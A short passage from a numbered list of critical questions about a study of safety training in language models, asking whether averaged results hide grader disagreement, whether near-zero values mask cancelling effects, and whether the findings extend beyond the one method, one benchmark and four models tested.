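6. **Does the average hide disagreement?** At $\beta$ = 0.05, H raised safety by 0.25 points when Qwen 3 32B was the grader, but by only 0.01 when GPT-5 mini was. Since the training data changed with the grader, we can't tell which caused the difference.
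7. **Does a value near zero mean no effect, or two effects that cancel?** The marginal contributions behind the value will answer this.
8. **Do the claims go beyond the stages and models tested?** Plaut studied one training method, one benchmark and four models that he describes as well short of the state of the art. His results can't tell us how safety training holds up under RL, or in a much more capable agent.
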